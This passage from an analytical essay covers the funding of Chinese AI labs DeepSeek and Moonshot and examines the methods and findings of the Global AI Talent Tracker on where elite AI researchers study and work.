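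The state had remained an investor throughout. According to work by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, cited in the history, China created an average of 238 new government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018. These funds invested across more of the country than private funds, which clustered on the coast. The 2017 plan redirected this system toward AI. Such support is easy to overlook in a study of reprimands, because the same private firm can receive state money one year and be fined the next.

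### Money and control at DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, not the state or the platform companies. It first raised outside money in June 2026, well over a year after its R1 model surprised the industry. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself. Many had expected the state's main chip fund to lead the round.

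The second round, in October, was about twice as large, at 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). State investors supplied 27 percent of it, up from 2 percent in the first round, and about 19 percent of the two rounds together. These figures come from 凤凰网's *DeepSeek千亿融资名单曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

The national AI fund supplied less than half of the state money, investing only about 1 billion yuan in each round. The largest state contributors were the telecom operator China Mobile and the brokerage Citic Securities, which each provided about 7.7 percent of the second round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Citic is also preparing DeepSeek's planned listing on the STAR Market, so it has a commercial reason to invest.

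The money has bought little formal control. In the first round, every outside investor except the national AI fund gave up its voting rights. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that the investors in the second round have none either. The Chinese state has other ways to influence a company, and the restrictions on DeepSeek's staff didn't need a shareholder vote.

Tencent, a target of the 2021 campaign, has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek over the two rounds, and Meituan joined the second. The battery maker CATL and its chairman have invested 15 billion yuan. The crackdown may have been meant to move capital from software to hardware, but CATL, a hardware company, is now using some of its profits to fund a software lab. Government steering can explain this only if Beijing now counts language models among its strategic technologies, which it probably does.

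Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin founded after returning from the United States, has followed a similar path. It raised $3.5 billion in July 2026, well above its target of $1 billion to $2 billion, after its Kimi K3 model performed nearly as well as the best American models. The round valued the company at $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose title gives the figure in Singapore dollars. 新浪网's *全明星股东阵营！国家队集中入股，Kimi目标估值飙升至超3300亿* (2026) reported that month that state investors known as the "national team" had also taken stakes.

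Moonshot now has the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how long after a publicly available closed model each open model reached the same benchmark score. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in November 2026. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, but the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading open-weight model in that field, GLM-5.3, comes from another Chinese company, Z.ai.

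Hardware is still the weaker side, though the state has long favored it. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. DeepSeek doubled the target for its second funding round partly because chips had become expensive. During the four months it was raising money, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times what it cost in most other countries.

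## Where elite AI researchers come from and where they work

Chinese AI companies need researchers as well as money and chips, and some of the best researchers have had careers in both China and the United States. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and returned to China in 2023 to start the company. MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which is widely quoted but easy to misquote, tried to count such careers on a large scale.

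### How the tracker counts people

For the first edition, Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee took a random sample of 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019. They recorded where each went to college, went to graduate school and worked. A researcher's "origin" is the country of their undergraduate degree, so someone who grew up in Shanghai but went to college in Boston counts as American. Graduate students count as researchers, so "working in China" can mean studying there.

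In *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the essay that accompanied the first edition of MacroPolo's study, Sheehan and Banerjee described researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers. That number comes from the conference's acceptance rate. NeurIPS accepted 21.6 percent of the 6,614 papers submitted in 2019, according to *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021). But this is a share of papers, not people, and many people who work in AI never submit to NeurIPS. The conference also accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so "elite" now covers a much larger group.

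Workplaces are harder to classify by country than degrees. Kaiming He, a Tsinghua graduate, co-wrote a paper on deep residual learning at Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing. The paper is the most cited of this century by Nature's count, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article Damien Ma wrote for The Washington Post. Whether a job at that laboratory counts as American or Chinese depends on whether it is classified by the employer's headquarters or by location.

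The 2020 essay counted researchers by their institution's headquarters when it described the makeup of American institutions, but by location when it reported that 34 percent of Chinese-educated researchers were in China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used the same data and put 37 percent at Chinese institutions. The Microsoft example suggests that counting by headquarters would give a lower number than counting by location. Chinese companies' laboratories abroad might explain the higher number, but the difference is only about six of the roughly 200 Chinese-educated people in the sample.

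MacroPolo had tried out the approach in two smaller studies in 2019. The first, *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts*, estimated that a quarter of the 3,824 authors at NeurIPS 2018 were Chinese-born, and that 59 percent of these were at American institutions and 33 percent at Chinese ones. It used a random sample of 69 authors with Chinese surnames, and counted Microsoft's Beijing staff as working at an American institution. The second, Joy Dantong Ma's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving*, covered ten years of the conference and found that about three-quarters of the Chinese-educated authors were working abroad.

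### The three editions

MacroPolo repeated the tracker for NeurIPS 2022 in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). Damien Ma and Binyi Yang produced the third edition, which covers NeurIPS 2025 authors, for Carnegie China in September 2026. The altered "Version 3.0" on the MacroPolo Archive site is not part of this series. Where Carnegie's and MacroPolo's figures for 2022 differ, the table gives both, with Carnegie's first. The two retention rates for 2019 are by location and by institution.

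| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Chinese origin | 29% | 46% or 47% | 57% |
| American origin | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% or 28% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% or 42% | 34% |
| China's retention rate | 34% or 37% | 57% | 69% |

China overtook the United States as a workplace for elite AI researchers between 2022 and 2025 on either set of figures. The American share fell by 12 percentage points if it started at 46 percent, or by 8 if it started at 42 percent.

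A switch from counting researchers by location to counting them by their employer's headquarters might explain the difference. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* found that most top-tier researchers outside academia in Europe worked for American companies, such as Google's DeepMind in London. Counting them by headquarters would raise the American share, and counting Microsoft's Beijing staff the same way would slightly lower China's. Both figures move in those directions, but this explanation is only an inference. Leaving out people with incomplete career histories could have had a similar effect.

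In its 2022 edition, MacroPolo reported that 42 percent of all top-tier researchers worked outside their country of origin. This is a different measure from the American share, which is also 42 percent.

The samples have different weaknesses. In the sample of 675 people, chance could move a share by about four percentage points, and China's retention rate by about seven. The 2025 sample covers 10,280 people, about 40 percent of all authors, so chance matters very little. But its career histories come from OpenReview, NeurIPS's submission platform, where researchers enter their own details. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), Ma and Yang processed the histories with AI coding tools and human checks. If researchers from some countries are more likely to enter a complete history, even a sample this large will be skewed.

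In a separate count of NeurIPS authors, which 凤凰网 also reports, The Economist found that the share who started out in China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 51 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure is six points below Carnegie's, a gap too large for chance in Carnegie's sample to explain, but both counts show a very large increase.

### More graduates, and more who stay

The share of elite AI researchers who work in China can rise because more of them studied there or because more of those who studied there stay. Researchers who studied in China and stayed made up about 26 percent of the whole sample in 2022 (a 46 percent origin share times a 57 percent retention rate) and about 39 percent in 2025 (57 percent times 69 percent). If only the origin share or only the retention rate had changed, the 2025 figure would have been about 32 percent. Each change therefore explains about half of the 13-point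 rise.

This calculation works only if the origin and workplace figures are shares of the same sample, and retention is a share of everyone in that sample with a Chinese first degree. The denominators probably match, at least closely, since The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the workplace shares as 27.1 and 40.6 percent, each about one point above the corresponding product.

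If the extra percentage point is people who studied elsewhere and now work in China, only about 3 percent of the elite researchers in China in 2025 had taken their first degree abroad. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes how China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants to attract foreigners. So far, though, the growth in its number of elite researchers has come almost entirely from its own graduates.

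Ma and Yang say retention likely rose because China's AI industry offered more jobs and the US tightened its visa rules. *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ma called the industry "formidable" and pointed to DeepSeek and Moonshot. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long US visa delays and prosecutions of Chinese researchers that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The tracker records where people ended up but not why, so its data can't show how much of the rise in retention came from Chinese jobs and how much from American restrictions.

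Among researchers working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment edition. Asia Business Daily gives the 2022 share as 38 percent, which would make the 2025 share about 42 percent. Over the same period, the share of all Chinese-educated researchers who were in the United States fell from more than a third to about a quarter, as estimated from these figures. Both changes were possible because the number of Chinese graduates in the field grew so fast.

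Ma and Yang also report that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures almost certainly cover moves over whole careers, not a single year, because each is close to the difference between how many people in the sample work in the country and how many took their first degree there.

### Why few returns and rising retention are compatible

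In 2020, MacroPolo calculated that the United States would lose 29 percent of its top-tier AI researchers if it revoked the visas and immigration status of every researcher of Chinese origin and they all went back to China. Applied to the 2019 shares, that loss would have left about 42 percent of the world's top-tier researchers in the United States and 28 percent in China. MacroPolo found the same shares for 2022, although no such expulsion had happened.

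The 2019 sample included 100 people of Chinese origin at American institutions, and few of them had returned to China by 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone elsewhere.

Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up traced researchers who had left China by 2019, while the tracker calculates its retention rate from a new set of authors in each edition, many of them early in their careers. Ten returns would raise the 2019 group's retention rate by only about five points, from 37 to 42 percent, so most of the increase to 69 percent must come from newer researchers, who either never left China or had returned by the time they appeared in the sample.

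Sheehan and Zhuang also thought America was keeping the Chinese researchers it had but losing some of its ability to attract new ones. A study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford describes the same change at companies that build leading models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* that China now produces researchers for such models who have never trained, worked or published abroad.

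A head count probably understates the importance of the researchers who returned. Two of the ten founded startups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top Chinese universities. Yang was the lead author of widely cited papers at Carnegie Mellon, and many American startups now build on the Kimi models from his company, Moonshot.

### What "half of top AI researchers" means

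The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.: Talent* covered the 2022 edition and reported that China was generating "almost half the world's top A.I. researchers." This is a fair summary if "generating" means giving people their first degrees, but under 30 percent of these researchers worked in China.

Other reports are less careful. Asia Business Daily wrote that most AI talent had graduated from American undergraduate programs, when the figure was about 18 percent. The Economist counted researchers by where they earned their first degrees, but City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* described them as researchers who "began their careers in China." Someone who left Beijing at 22 for a doctorate in California may never have had a job in China. NCUSCR's *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), from an American group that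 promotes relations with China, avoids the problem by adding that not all the researchers from China stay there.

The 2026 edition's ratio of 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022, compares people of Chinese origin working in the United States with people of American origin working in China. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes the "one" as a researcher who "made the reverse move" from the United States to China, which makes it sound like a count of returning Chinese researchers. A Chinese researcher who returned from the United States, as Yang Zhilin did, falls on neither side of the ratio. The ratio is lopsided partly because the sample has more than four times as many people of Chinese origin as of American origin.

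In The Washington Post, Ma used the new figures to argue that the United States should revoke a proclamation from Trump's first term that restricts the entry of Chinese graduate students. The tracker is good evidence that American AI research depends on people educated in China, but it can't show how many more would come without the proclamation.

Conference authorship is also an imperfect measure of the skill needed to build a leading model. NeurIPS papers cover many kinds of AI research, and companies don't publish some of their most valuable work. According to 凤凰网, The Economist found that 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, compared with roughly 42 percent of NeurIPS authors in the United States who had a Chinese first degree. The groups are not fully comparable, because building a product takes many people who don't write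 research papers. Half of the people on a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory were from China. The Hoover Institution analyzed the people at DeepSeek itself, which is better evidence about that company but weaker evidence about a whole country.

### Universities, employers and the state

The case for the state's role is strongest in training. China's leading universities are public, and The Economist found that nine of the ten universities with the most graduates among NeurIPS 2025 authors were Chinese. Joy Dantong Ma said in 2019 that AI education had spread from Tsinghua and Peking University to less prestigious universities such as Dalian University of Technology. Ma also said the government had put most of its resources into training more people rather than giving them reasons to stay in China.

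The 2017 plan was to correct this with special recruitment channels and competitive pay. China's retention rate has since roughly doubled, but that doesn't prove the plan worked, because private AI companies were growing and American visa rules were tightening at the same time. The national totals can't separate these causes, because a professor at Tsinghua, an engineer at Alibaba and a doctoral student with a company grant each add one person to the number working in China.

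Google ranked first among institutions in 2022. Peking University ranked first in 2025, followed by Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST. The Carnegie Endowment edition describes KAIST as third in "producing" talent, whereas Stan treats the list as a ranking of workplaces. Stan's reading makes more sense, since Google could not have come first in a ranking of where people earned their degrees.

Peking University, which is public, has replaced Google, a private American company, as the institution with the most elite authors. Google's research hasn't necessarily become weaker, since the company may just be publishing less of it. Universities also have an advantage because the count includes doctoral students. The ranking doesn't show who paid for the research or how elite authors in China are divided between public and private employers. Dozens of companies could together employ more of these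 authors than Peking University without any of them ranking near it.

Many of the students in the count will also change sectors. Of the 87 people who stayed in the United States, 41 now work for companies, 40 are professors and six are still finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Many were at universities in 2019 and have since moved to companies. If Peking University's students follow a similar path, many of the people who put it first in 2025 will end up at private firms. The ten who went back to China split about evenly between universities and companies, but ten people are far too few to generalize from.
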